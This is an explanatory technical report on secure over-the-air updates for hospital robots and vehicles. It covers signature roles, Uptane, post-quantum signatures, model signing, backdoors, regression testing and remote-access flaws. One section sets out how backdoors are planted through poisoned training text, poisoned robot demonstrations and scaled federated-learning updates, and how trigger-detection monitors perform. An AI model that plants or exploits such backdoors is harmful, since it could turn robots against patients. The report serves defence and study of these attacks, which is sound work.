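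Expiry dates defend against a freeze attack, in which someone keeps a device on an old version by hiding newer ones. Without them, the robot couldn't distinguish between a maker that had released nothing new and an attacker replaying last month's timestamp file. If the file expires after a day, an attacker can replay it only until then. The robot also needs a trustworthy clock, since anyone who can set the clock back can make an expired file look valid again.

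Expiry reveals the attack but doesn't deliver the missing update, so the maker has to decide what the robot should do when its metadata expires. Raising an alarm is usually better than shutting down, because if the robots shut down, anyone who can block the network can stop the whole fleet.

A role can also require several signatures. With a threshold of two, for example, the robot accepts the role's metadata only if it is signed with at least two of three listed keys. The maker can then lose one key and still sign updates. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting any particular key in a year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of getting at least two of the three is 3p² − 2p³ with p = 0.05, or about 0.7%. But if all three keys are on one server, a single break-in yields all of them and the chance is 5% again.

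The root role lets the maker replace a stolen key in every machine already sold, a problem that Annex 5 leaves open. The keyholders take the root keys out of the safe and sign a new root file that drops the stolen key and names another. A robot accepts the file if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it. The stolen key is then useless against every robot that has received the file. But if thieves have enough root keys to meet the threshold, they can sign a root file too, and the maker may have to send technicians to each robot.

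### Uptane's two repositories

TUF was designed for ordinary software repositories, where every client sees the same list of files. A carmaker has to send different software to different cars, and each car contains many controllers whose software versions must be compatible. Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles. *zk-ScalHard* (Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues, 2026) calls Uptane the current industry standard for secure over-the-air updates.

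Uptane uses two repositories, each with its own set of the four roles. The image repository lists every image the maker has released, and people sign that list with offline keys. The director repository is an automated service that looks up what a vehicle is running and selects the images it should install, such as version 8 for the main computer and version 3 for the motor controller. The director's key has to be online because the service signs separate instructions for each vehicle.

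A controller that performs full verification checks the metadata from both repositories and installs an image only if the director has ordered it and the image repository lists the same file, with the same hash, hardware type and release counter. An attacker who breaks into only the director therefore can't introduce their own software. An attacker who has only the image repository's keys can list a malicious image but can't order any vehicle to install it.

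Small controllers may be too slow or have too little memory for all these checks. Uptane allows them to do partial verification, checking only the director's metadata. The vehicle's main computer, which Uptane calls the primary, must fully verify an image before passing it on. Partial verification is therefore reasonably safe unless an attacker controls the main computer.

### A stolen director key

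Suppose robot 412 uses Uptane, with full verification on its main computer and partial verification on its wheel-motor controller. An attacker has copied the online key that the director uses to sign its orders and their expiry dates, and can intercept the robot's connection to the back end.

The attacker signs an order for a malicious image. The order passes the director check, but the main computer rejects the image because it isn't listed in the image repository's metadata, which the attacker can't sign. The wheel-motor controller, which uses only partial verification, would accept the image, but it receives files only through the main computer. An attacker who also controlled the main computer could therefore send harmful software to the controller. The controller could still refuse to start that software if its own secure boot required a signature from an offline key. Partial verification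 saves money, but it is a poor choice for a safety-critical component.

The attacker then tries to make the robot install version 5. Replaying the director's old order for it fails because that order has expired and has a lower version number than the latest order. So the attacker signs a new one. The image is genuine, and the image repository may still list it, but the main computer rejects it because its release counter, which was signed offline, is 5 and the robot is running 7. Without that comparison, the robot would install version 5 and its known flaws.

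When the maker releases version 8, the attacker withholds it. They can use the director key to sign a fresh order for version 7 every day and pass on the image repository's metadata unchanged. Every check succeeds, even if that metadata lists version 8, because the director decides which version robot 412 should install. The robot stays on version 7 and raises no alarm. If the attacker only blocked the connection, the metadata would expire and the robot would raise an alarm.

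The last column of the table shows what changes if the director's metadata needs signatures from two of three keys and the attacker has one.

| Attacker's attempt | One director key is enough | Two of three director keys needed |
|---|---|---|
| Install a malicious image | Main computer rejects it. Motor controller accepts it if the attacker also controls the main computer | Both reject the order |
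| Return from version 7 to version 5 | Main computer rejects it because of the release counter | Main computer rejects the order before comparing counters |
| Withhold version 8 | Robot accepts fresh orders for version 7 and raises no alarm | Robot rejects the false orders, its metadata expires and it raises an alarm |

In all three cases, an attacker who has one of the three keys can do little more than block the connection. This protection works only if the maker runs the signing services separately, preferably with different administrators. Running them separately costs money and adds a way for updates to fail, since two services must be working before any robot can receive an order.

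### Proving to the back end what is running

A maker that suspects a freeze attack can use attestation, which lets each robot prove which software versions it is running. As the robot starts up, protected hardware records the hash of each program before the program runs. The back end later sends the robot a nonce, a random number used only once. The hardware signs the nonce and the hashes together, using a key that never leaves the chip. The back end then compares the hashes with those of the maker's releases, and the nonce shows that the report is new.

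An update package can be authentic while the device requesting it is suspicious, so a valid signature isn't enough to decide whether the device may have the update (Puppala, 2026, *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices*). Puppala proposes basing that decision on the device's behaviour as well as its credentials, but tested the idea only on synthetic data.

Uptane includes a simpler form of reporting, in which each controller signs a report containing the hash of its firmware, a time, a nonce and a flag for detected attacks. The main computer bundles these reports into a manifest for the whole vehicle, and the director checks the signatures before choosing updates. The report's reliability depends on what computes the hash. If the controller's ordinary software computes it, an attacker who has replaced that software can make the controller report version 7's hash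 while running something else. Hashes that protected hardware records before the software starts are harder to fake, but they also don't reveal an intruder who changes only the working memory.

Tangade and colleagues designed zk-ScalHard to make the manifest smaller and reveal less about the car. Their simulated car has 100 controllers in four zones of 25. A chip derives its secret from a physical unclonable function, which uses tiny manufacturing differences unique to that chip, instead of storing a secret key. Each controller sends an authentication code to the computer in charge of its zone. That computer produces a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data showing that all 25 codes match the expected state without revealing them. The car's central computer combines the four proofs into one, and the back end checks only the combined proof.

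With 100 controllers, zk-ScalHard reduced the message to the back end from 98.6 kilobytes under Uptane to 809 bytes. The time to check it fell from 15.47 seconds to 2.1 seconds, and producing a proof took about 4.2 seconds. zk-ScalHard's checking time stayed the same however many controllers the car had, and it outperformed Uptane starting at 14 controllers.

Tangade and colleagues ran the comparison on a laptop using Uptane's Python reference code, so the times are a poor guide to performance on car hardware. Uptane's code needed about 155 milliseconds for each controller's report, whereas an optimised library on such a laptop checks an ordinary signature in well under a millisecond. Much of the speed-up probably comes from this slow baseline. The saving in data is real but small compared with a software image of several hundred megabytes. A delivery robot with five or six controllers would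 be below the crossover point and gain no speed.

The privacy also means that the back end learns only whether the car as a whole is in the expected state, not which controller has which version. Uptane's director uses those versions to choose updates, and the maker needs them to trace a false one. Tangade and colleagues also describe zk-ScalHard as resistant to quantum computers, but their prototype uses Groth16, a proof system that a large quantum computer could break.

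### When the cryptography ages

All these checks fail if someone can forge a signature without the private key. Most deployed devices use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of a related problem, the discrete logarithm. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems and work out the private key from the public one. Anyone who did this could sign software that a robot with that public key in its fuses would accept. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, the NSA calls this threat "trust now, exploit later".

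AI has made the timing less certain. The NSA did not identify the cryptographic systems affected by the AI companies' discoveries in its warning of 2 December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic later said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no scheme and are not publishing their methods. They added that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to those standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

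The public statements don't identify an affected signature scheme. RSA and elliptic-curve signatures are the obvious candidates because the post-quantum standards are meant to replace them. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes an investor, Nic Carter, who speculated that a faster method for factoring or computing discrete logarithms on ordinary computers was one of two possible explanations. Nobody has announced a demonstrated break of RSA-2048, a widely used key size, according to Eurasia Review's *The NSA’s Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* (2026).

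One of Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November presents a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. ML-DSA's security depends on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The algorithm beats earlier methods only at sizes far beyond those in use. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that it falls far short of breaking the standard, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, and NIST (2026) remains confident in ML-DSA after its own assessment. Anthropic is a little more cautious and, in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), calls the result "a limited signal" that someone could find weaknesses in structured lattices in the future.

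Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for a later post-quantum signature standard. The attack affected no production system, but a maker that had built HAWK permanently into its chips in advance would have had a serious problem. New algorithms can also prove weak, so a robot may need to change its signature scheme more than once.

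The official deadlines are also moving. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., October 2026) sets out NIST's plan for the change, which will disallow quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Less than six weeks later, NIST said it would publish a faster timetable but gave no new dates (Biometric Update, *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*). These rules cover US standards and federal systems, so a maker of hospital robots may not have to follow them, though its chip suppliers probably will.

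### What the new signatures demand of a small controller

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than the ones they replace. The table gives sizes for one common setting of each scheme.

| Scheme | What its security depends on | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| LMS, 192-bit hashes | A hash function | 48 bytes | 1,140 bytes |
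| SLH-DSA-128s | A hash function | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |

A few extra kilobytes make no difference when a robot downloads a large image over Wi-Fi, but they matter more on the network inside the machine. A classic frame on a CAN bus, the internal network of most cars, carries 8 bytes of data, so an elliptic-curve signature takes 8 frames and an ML-DSA-87 signature takes 579. Full verification under Uptane can involve eight metadata files, four from each repository. With one signature per file, the signatures alone total about 37 kilobytes for ML-DSA-87 and 512 bytes for elliptic curves, and more if a threshold requires several signatures on a file. This may tempt makers to leave more controllers on partial verification.

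Processing time is a smaller problem. According to *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025), lattice schemes are often as fast as elliptic curves and sometimes faster. Working memory can be scarcer. A simple implementation of ML-DSA needs tens of kilobytes to check a signature, which may be all that a motor controller has. Programmers can reduce the memory needed by accepting a slower check. Hash-based schemes such as LMS need little more than a hash function, which the controller needs anyway.

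For US national security systems, slides by Stern (2026) list LMS or a similar scheme, XMSS, for signing software and firmware, and ML-DSA-87 for general signatures. LMS also avoids the doubt about structured lattices. But it places a burden on the maker, because each LMS key can make only a limited number of signatures and must never use the same one-time part twice. If an engineer restored the signing machine from an old backup and the machine reused a part, an attacker could forge a signature. NIST therefore requires signing in hardware that tracks which parts it has used.

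The signature limit hardly matters for images. A maker that signs 50 images a year for 15 years needs 750 signatures, and a large LMS key can make 2²⁰ (1,048,576). A director that signs one fresh order a day for each of 1,000 robots needs 365,000 signatures a year and would use up the same key in less than three years. With 200,000 cars, it would use up the key in about five days. LMS therefore suits the offline image keys, while the director needs a scheme without this limit, such as ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* confirms that the lattice attack does not affect SLH-DSA, but SLH-DSA signatures are the largest in the table.

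A robot already in a hospital is harder to protect. The maker can send it an updater that checks LMS signatures, which protects later downloads, but the read-only code will still check the boot loader with the old elliptic-curve key. Anyone who can forge that signature and write to the robot's storage can replace the boot loader and every check that follows it. The update still helps, because the attacker now needs another way to write to the storage. To remove the weakness, the maker has to replace the chip. MeriTalk reports that the NSA tells operators to plan for hardware replacement where necessary, and CBS News reports that the agency wants them to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately.

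A new robot can have two signature schemes built in from the start. An attacker must break both schemes if the robot requires both signatures, but only the weaker one if it accepts either. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (June 2026) discusses requiring both as protection against errors in the new ML-DSA software, and includes a case study of failures in software for Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA. The older elliptic-curve signature adds only 64 bytes and protects against such programming mistakes, but it would not help against a quantum computer if ML-DSA also failed. To cover that case, the second scheme should be hash-based.

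The chip also needs room for another key and a way to permanently switch off an old scheme, and the controller needs spare memory and processing power for algorithms that don't exist yet. Most hospitals have no way of checking any of this. An opinion piece in Eurasia Review suggests that purchase contracts for long-lived equipment should include tested and costed obligations to change the cryptography. For a robot with a ten-year life, the buyer and seller would then agree before the sale who pays for a new chip.

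## What does a valid signature leave unproven when the update is an AI model?

Version 8 of the hospital robots' software contains the network that the maker's engineers retrained to stop the robots halting in front of glass doors. Suppose the update's signature is valid, its release counter is correct, and robot 412 restarts without trouble. The maker now knows that robot 412 has the network its engineers released, but not whether that network will steer safely around a bed. With ordinary code, a reviewer can at least read the lines that control braking, but nobody can reliably tell from reading a network's millions of weights what the robot will do.

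### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, a configuration file and, for a language model, the table used to split text into pieces. If the maker signed each file separately, a device could end up with new weights and an old configuration, each with a valid signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, therefore recommends one signature over a manifest that lists the hash of every file. A computer can hash the files in parallel, and a device that needs only some of them can check only those.

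The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another industry body, has turned this into a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software tool in April 2025, with support for models of any format and size. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) later described the format. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. A publisher can sign with its own key, with a company certificate or through Sigstore, a service that leaves less for a thief to steal because it issues a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's login.

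NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signed each model automatically during upload and recorded the signature in a public log. IBM signs its Granite models but calls signing an experimental feature that may still change. All three cases involve catalogues where developers download models, so they don't show how many robot makers check a model's signature. A robot maker's own update image already has a signature that covers the weights, so OMS helps at an earlier stage, when the maker's engineers download someone else's model to build on.

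A device often runs a different file from the one the publisher signed. To fit a model on a small computer, engineers quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantised models on the Hugging Face site. None recorded enough for an outsider to reproduce the quantised file from the original, partly because the file format has no field for the build environment. In a closer trial of four collections, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly after adding two settings that the publishers had left out, so better records would solve much of the problem.

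A robot maker can avoid it by quantising the network itself, then testing and signing the quantised version. Testing only the original would be risky even if the quantisation were honest, because an attacker can craft weights that behave well at full precision and badly once quantised. Liu and Tsai acknowledge that reproducing the quantised file would not reveal such an attack.

### Linking weights to their training

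A maker can also sign a statement about how it produced the weights. *Software attestations*, part of the SLSA framework for software supply chains, calls such an authenticated statement a software attestation. It differs from the attestation in which a robot proves to the back end what it is running. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) says a training record should contain the versions and hashes of the datasets, the training code, the software libraries, the main settings and random seeds, the hardware, and the hash of the finished weights, which ties the record to one particular model.

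For version 8, the record might show that the weights came from dataset 12, which includes 3,000 new pictures of glass doors, and a particular version of the training script. If the maker later learns that a supplier tampered with dataset 12, it can find every release that used that dataset. Without the record, its engineers would have to reconstruct this history from old emails and folders.

The record is still only the signer's claim. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could swap the weights in between. But a signer can lie about the training data or unknowingly record the hash of a poisoned dataset. According to Tan and colleagues, makers rarely bind such claims to the files cryptographically. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that no efficient way yet exists to bind evidence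 about training data to the resulting model. In June 2025, OpenSSF was still only planning to add training-data sources to OMS.

In principle, an auditor could repeat the training and compare the weights. Liu and Tsai had trouble reproducing quantisation, a far shorter computation, so probably few auditors could reproduce the training of a large network.

### A backdoor planted in training

A backdoor is behaviour that a network learns in training and shows only when a particular trigger appears. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. The maker then signs a network that already contains the backdoor.

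*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many examples this takes. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a normal passage, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

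The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not make the attack meaningfully less effective. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Fine-tuning a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests after a trigger showed the same pattern. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

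A maker therefore can't rely on a large dataset for protection. But the study doesn't show that such a backdoor would survive in a product. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training persist through realistic safety training, and in one experiment further clean training gradually weakened them. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more examples.

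Neural networks that control robots learn partly from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person guiding the robot through a task. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, poisoned about 1% of the demonstrations used to train networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into arm movements. The trigger was an extra object in the scene. The attack was meant to make the arm ignore its instruction when that object appeared, pick it up and put it on a plate.

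In one set of simulated tasks, the arm completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of 500 runs with the trigger. Without the trigger, it completed its instructed task in 95.2% of runs, compared with a published figure of 97.6% for the unpoisoned network. Huang and colleagues then trained a real arm with 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks, using a blue cup as the trigger. With the cup on the table, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its instructed task in 72. Without the cup, it succeeded in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for a clean network, a difference too small to make a tester suspect sabotage.

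This attacker was unusually powerful, because Huang and colleagues controlled the training procedure as well as the two demonstrations and tuned the trigger's appearance to suit the network. An earlier method, GoBA, only mixes poisoned demonstrations into ordinary training. In the same simulation at the same 1%, it completed the attacker's task in 7.6% of runs, but the arm still failed its proper task in 93.6%. A dishonest data supplier might therefore struggle to make a robot do something specific but could fairly easily make it fail when the trigger appears. Retraining on clean data did little to remove Huang and colleagues' backdoor, which still worked in 73.4% of runs after 5,000 more steps.

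The trigger doesn't have to be an object. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), a driving model reacts to several other cars moving in a coordinated pattern, and extra training teaches it to ignore similar patterns. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the trigger is the robot's own history. That attack succeeded in nearly every trial, while the robots usually completed at least 8 of 10 ordinary tasks.

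### A better average with new errors

An update can also make a network worse without an attacker. Training the network to recognise glass doors adjusts weights that it also uses to recognise beds, trolleys and people, so its response to all of them may shift slightly. The new version may then fail in situations that the old one handled, which engineers call a regression. A single case that goes from right to wrong is called a negative flip.

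Suppose the maker tests both versions on 10,000 recorded scenes. Version 7 handles 9,500 correctly and version 8 handles 9,700. But version 8 may have fixed 350 old errors and introduced 150 new ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of previously correct cases that the new model gets wrong, which here is 150 out of 9,500, or 1.6%. If most of those 150 scenes show patients on crutches, the hospital would have been better off with version 7.

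Checking only the cases where the old network was unsure can miss some flips. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a study of image classifiers, flips can also occur in cases the old network had classified with high confidence. For language models, the title of the 2026 study indicates that no universal signal predicts which answers will flip. The maker therefore has to run the old cases again.

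Waymo's driverless taxis may have had a regression on public roads, where they drove past school buses with red lights flashing or stop arms out. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the software prioritized not blocking other vehicles over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025. The recall covers software from the 20 August release up to the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. These dates suggest, but don't prove, that the August update introduced the fault.

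Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, far faster than it could have in workshops. But the NTSB, the US accident investigator, is examining further school-bus incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. Either the fix was incomplete or those incidents had another cause.

### Checks before the whole fleet gets the model

The easiest check is a regression suite, a fixed collection of scenes that every new version must handle. It should include each past accident and near miss. The maker should compare the old and new versions scene by scene, and stop the release if the new version fails a dangerous scene that the old one handled, even if the average score has improved. A suite can only contain situations that somebody thought to save, and it becomes less informative if engineers keep retraining the network until it passes.

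Simulation adds situations that nobody would stage with real people, such as a child running out from behind a bed. A simulated robot can also drive thousands of kilometres overnight. But a simulator that draws glass without realistic reflections would be a poor test of version 8, whose purpose is to handle glass doors.

Next, the maker can test the new network on real robots in what is often called shadow mode. Version 7 continues to steer while version 8 receives the same camera images and computes the path it would have taken. The robot records where the two disagree, and engineers review those moments. Version 8's mistakes put no patient at risk, and all 1,000 robots can take part if their computers have room for two networks. However, engineers can't observe the consequences of version 8's choices. If version 8 would have turned left when version 7 turned right, the next image still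 shows the view after the right turn.

A staged rollout then lets version 8 steer, on perhaps 50 robots at first. If no problems appear, the maker widens the release. If problems do appear, it returns those 50 robots to version 7, and the fault never affects the other 950. The first hospitals should differ in layout, lighting and floors, since 50 robots in one modern building would drive down the same few corridors every day.

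### How far the robots have to drive

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that many safety arguments have to be statistical because a self-driving machine's surroundings vary too much to test every case. For a staged rollout, the maker needs to know how much it can conclude from a period without collisions.

Let λ be the average number of collisions per kilometre. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of having none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

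The robots must therefore drive 300,000 km without a collision to show, at this confidence level, that version 8 has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. If each robot covers 20 km a day, this takes the whole fleet 15 days, but a first stage of 50 robots would need 300 days. If a collision happens, the required distance increases, even if the true rate is low enough.

| Collisions during the trial | Distance needed | 50 robots | 1,000 robots |
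|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 km | 300 days | 15 days |
| One | 474,000 km | 474 days | 24 days |
| Two | 630,000 km | 630 days | 32 days |

Few makers would wait 300 days, especially if the update also contains a security fix. Two weeks is more realistic, and in that time 50 robots drive 14,000 km. If they have no collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate is about 21 per 100,000 km, which is 21 times the target. A network that causes one collision every 10,000 km on average would still have a 25% chance of finishing the two weeks without one. A short first stage therefore catches the most obvious faults but misses many serious ones.

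The maker can count a more frequent event, such as hard stops. Showing fewer than one hard stop per 1,000 km takes only 3,000 km, or three days with 50 robots. This is useful as long as hard stops and collisions are correlated. They may not be after a model update, because a robot whose network fails to detect a glass door won't brake for it.

The count also restarts with each new network. A maker that retrains every month would need half of each month to complete 300,000 km, even with its whole fleet driving. It could argue that the previous version's record should partly count when the weights change only slightly, but negative flips make that argument weak.

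These figures apply only if the trial resembles later use. A driverless taxi company that tested an update only during the school holidays might meet no school buses, however far its cars drove.

### Why a rare trigger escapes

For an ordinary fault, the trial's kilometres are a sample of the conditions the robots will meet later. This is not true of a backdoor, because the attacker decides when the trigger appears. Suppose version 8 steers into people when it sees a particular pattern of coloured stickers. If nobody puts up the stickers during the trial, 300,000 km without a collision is equally likely with or without the backdoor, so it is no evidence against one. The attacker can then put up the stickers in ten hospitals on the same morning, and the trial's collision rate no longer applies.

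A longer trial would help only if the trigger sometimes appeared by chance. If it appeared once every 10 million km, a 300,000 km trial would have about a 3% chance of including it. An attacker can easily choose a rarer trigger, such as two objects that nobody would normally place together. Regression suites and shadow mode have the same weakness, since the trigger is probably absent from their scenes too.

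One response is to monitor the neural network while it runs. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that learns the normal internal activity of a robot's neural network and raises an alarm when that activity changes, without needing to know the trigger. On tasks it had not seen before, the detector caught 100%, 83% and 74% of triggered runs for three attacks, with false alarms in 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of normal runs, respectively.

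These rates would be hard to tolerate in a hospital. If each of the 1,000 robots makes 50 trips a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.6% means about 300 needless alarms daily, and 8.6% means about 4,300. The maker could have the robot slow down instead of stopping, which would make each false alarm less disruptive. *TMT* also reports removing a backdoor by training the network to act the same with and without the trigger. This restored success on triggered tasks to 92–96%, but the defender first needs scenes that contain the trigger.

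The better time to stop a backdoor is before training, by controlling who can add data and inspecting what they add. A person can watch all 202 demonstrations, but nobody can read all the text used to train a large language model. A maker that builds on someone else's model therefore has to trust the publisher's data controls or limit what the model can command.

### When the robots train the model

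So far the maker has trained the network centrally and sent it to the robots. In federated learning, the robots do part of the training. Each one adjusts its copy of the network using its own camera images and sends the changed weights to the back end, which averages them and sends the combined network to every robot. The images stay in the hospital, which helps protect patients' privacy, but each robot can now influence all the others.

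Federated averaging, the standard method, weights each robot's change by the amount of data the robot trained on. If 100 robots with equal amounts of data take part in a round, each contributes 1% of the average. An attacker who controls one of them can multiply its change by 100, so that the full change remains after averaging. If the honest robots' changes are small, the combined network will be close to the one the attacker wanted. The back end then signs it, and 1,000 robots accept it as genuine.

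The back end can cap the size of each change, which forces the attacker to control more robots or spread the attack over many rounds. It can also replace the average with the median. If five robots propose changes to one weight of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and −5, the average is −0.98 but the median is 0.02. However, the median can also discard something important that an uncompromised robot has learned, for example if it is the only robot in a hospital with mirrored walls.

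Puppala combines several such checks. The back end rejects a change, or gives it less weight, if it is unusually large, lowers accuracy on held-back test data, or comes from a device whose software or behaviour looks suspicious. In a simulation with 240 devices, the resulting model still detected 84% of false update requests when a fifth of the participating devices were malicious. The model was built to predict faults and spot intrusions, so the result may not carry over to a network that steers a robot. Testing on held-back data would miss a backdoor unless the data happened to contain the trigger. Puppala describes defence against adaptive poisoning as an open research problem.

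Protecting privacy makes it harder to check the weight changes that robots send to the back end. Even when a robot doesn't send its images, its changed weights can reveal something about them. Secure aggregation prevents this by using cryptography to give the back end only the sum of all the changes. But the back end then can't check individual changes for suspicious ones, and it needs another way to enforce a size limit. A maker has to decide whether exposing private data or missing a malicious change is the greater risk. For a safety-critical network, it should probably keep the ability to inspect individual changes.

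Requiring each robot to sign its change and prove what software it is running would exclude strangers and many altered machines, but not an unaltered robot that has repeatedly been shown a misleading scene someone staged. The same applies if the robots upload camera images and the maker trains on them centrally, as it did for the glass doors. Either way, the maker should treat the result as a new release, with the full regression suite and a staged rollout, instead of letting the fleet retrain itself overnight. This delays improvements by weeks, but it gives the maker a chance to catch a bad network before it reaches all 1,000 robots.

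## Who may reach a deployed machine remotely, and with what powers?

The checks on updates and models determine what software a robot runs, but not who may access its camera or send it down a corridor. Annex 5 of R155 requires security controls on systems with remote access and lets the manufacturer choose them. That choice should depend on how much harm a remote user could do.

### Six levels of power

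The table ranks the forms of remote access from least to most powerful, using the hospital robots and ordinary cars as examples.

| Power | Who needs it | Worst misuse | Most useful controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Support staff, the hospital's IT department | Watching patients or tracking a car's owner | Access to assigned machines only, short storage times, logs |
| Send fixed commands | Nurses, car owners | Unlocking a stranger's car, stopping every robot at once | Ownership check on the server, limits on fleet-wide commands |
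| Advise an automated driver | Robotaxi assistants | Directing a car into a danger it can't detect | The car checks the advice and can refuse it |
| Drive remotely | Staff who free stuck machines | Steering into a person | Low top speed, one machine per session, automatic stop if the link fails |
| Open a diagnostic session | Technicians | Switching off protective functions | Consent from someone on site, a session that expires, a stationary machine |
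| Replace software | The maker's release engineers | Lasting control of the whole fleet | Offline signing keys, two-person approval, staged rollout |

In a diagnostic session, a technician reads fault codes, runs test routines and changes settings that ordinary users never see. Diagnostic access is more dangerous than remote driving because the technician may be able to remove the limits on a remote driver, such as the top speed.

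The ranking applies to a single machine, and it can reverse across a large fleet. Someone who can send only a stop command to all 1,000 robots in a fleet could do more harm than someone who can drive one of them.

Each power should require its own permission, so that a login for reading battery levels can't also open a diagnostic session. Shark's vacuums lacked this separation, because anyone who could send a command through the Exec_Command field could also change the vacuum's software.

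### Whose machine is it?

Authentication establishes who is asking for access, and authorisation decides what they may do and to which machine. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes the penetration tester Edwin Shuttleworth, who called the Shark flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Amazon's cloud recognised each vacuum's certificate but also accepted it for commands to other vacuums. An attacker could also read their home maps and the Wi-Fi passwords that the vacuums stored as plain text. IAPP's *Thought for the week* describes the same kind of failure in DJI's back end.

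Two flaws in robots from the Chinese maker Unitree show why each device needs its own key and why that alone is not enough. The first, UniPwn, affected Unitree's G1 humanoid and two models of robot dog. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* reports that the attack relied partly on hard-coded keys, which are written into the software. Robots with the same software normally share these keys, so someone who extracts one from a single robot can use it on the others.

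The second flaw, published by the researcher Olivier Laflamme in August 2026, involved each robot's own key. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes how Unitree's cloud service issued a robot's key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether the account owned that robot. With the key, someone within Bluetooth range could get into the robot's wireless setup, where a programming error let them take full control of the computer that moves the robot.

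Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, which stopped Laflamme's demonstration from working. But a check on the server can't revoke keys already issued, so someone who had copied one could still use it on a robot with the old software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., firmware that Unitree released on 1 September blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not verified this.

Laflamme also says that a hacked G1 could attack the next one within range. He tested this on two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far the attack would spread. It would be a particular worry in a hospital, where robots pass each other in the corridors.

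### Dealers and support staff

An ownership check works for customers, but dealers and support staff need access to machines they don't own. In two cases, researchers used this staff access to reach cars through the back end, without finding any flaw in the cars.

In June 2024, Sam Curry and four colleagues found that anyone could register as a dealer on Kia's dealer website. With that account, an attacker could look up a car's owner and transfer control of the car to someone else. *Hacking Kia* reports that the attack took about 30 seconds and required only a number plate. Depending on the model, the attacker could then locate, unlock or start the car, or use its camera. The owner received no notification. Cars with the hardware for Kia's connected service were vulnerable even if their owners had never subscribed to it.

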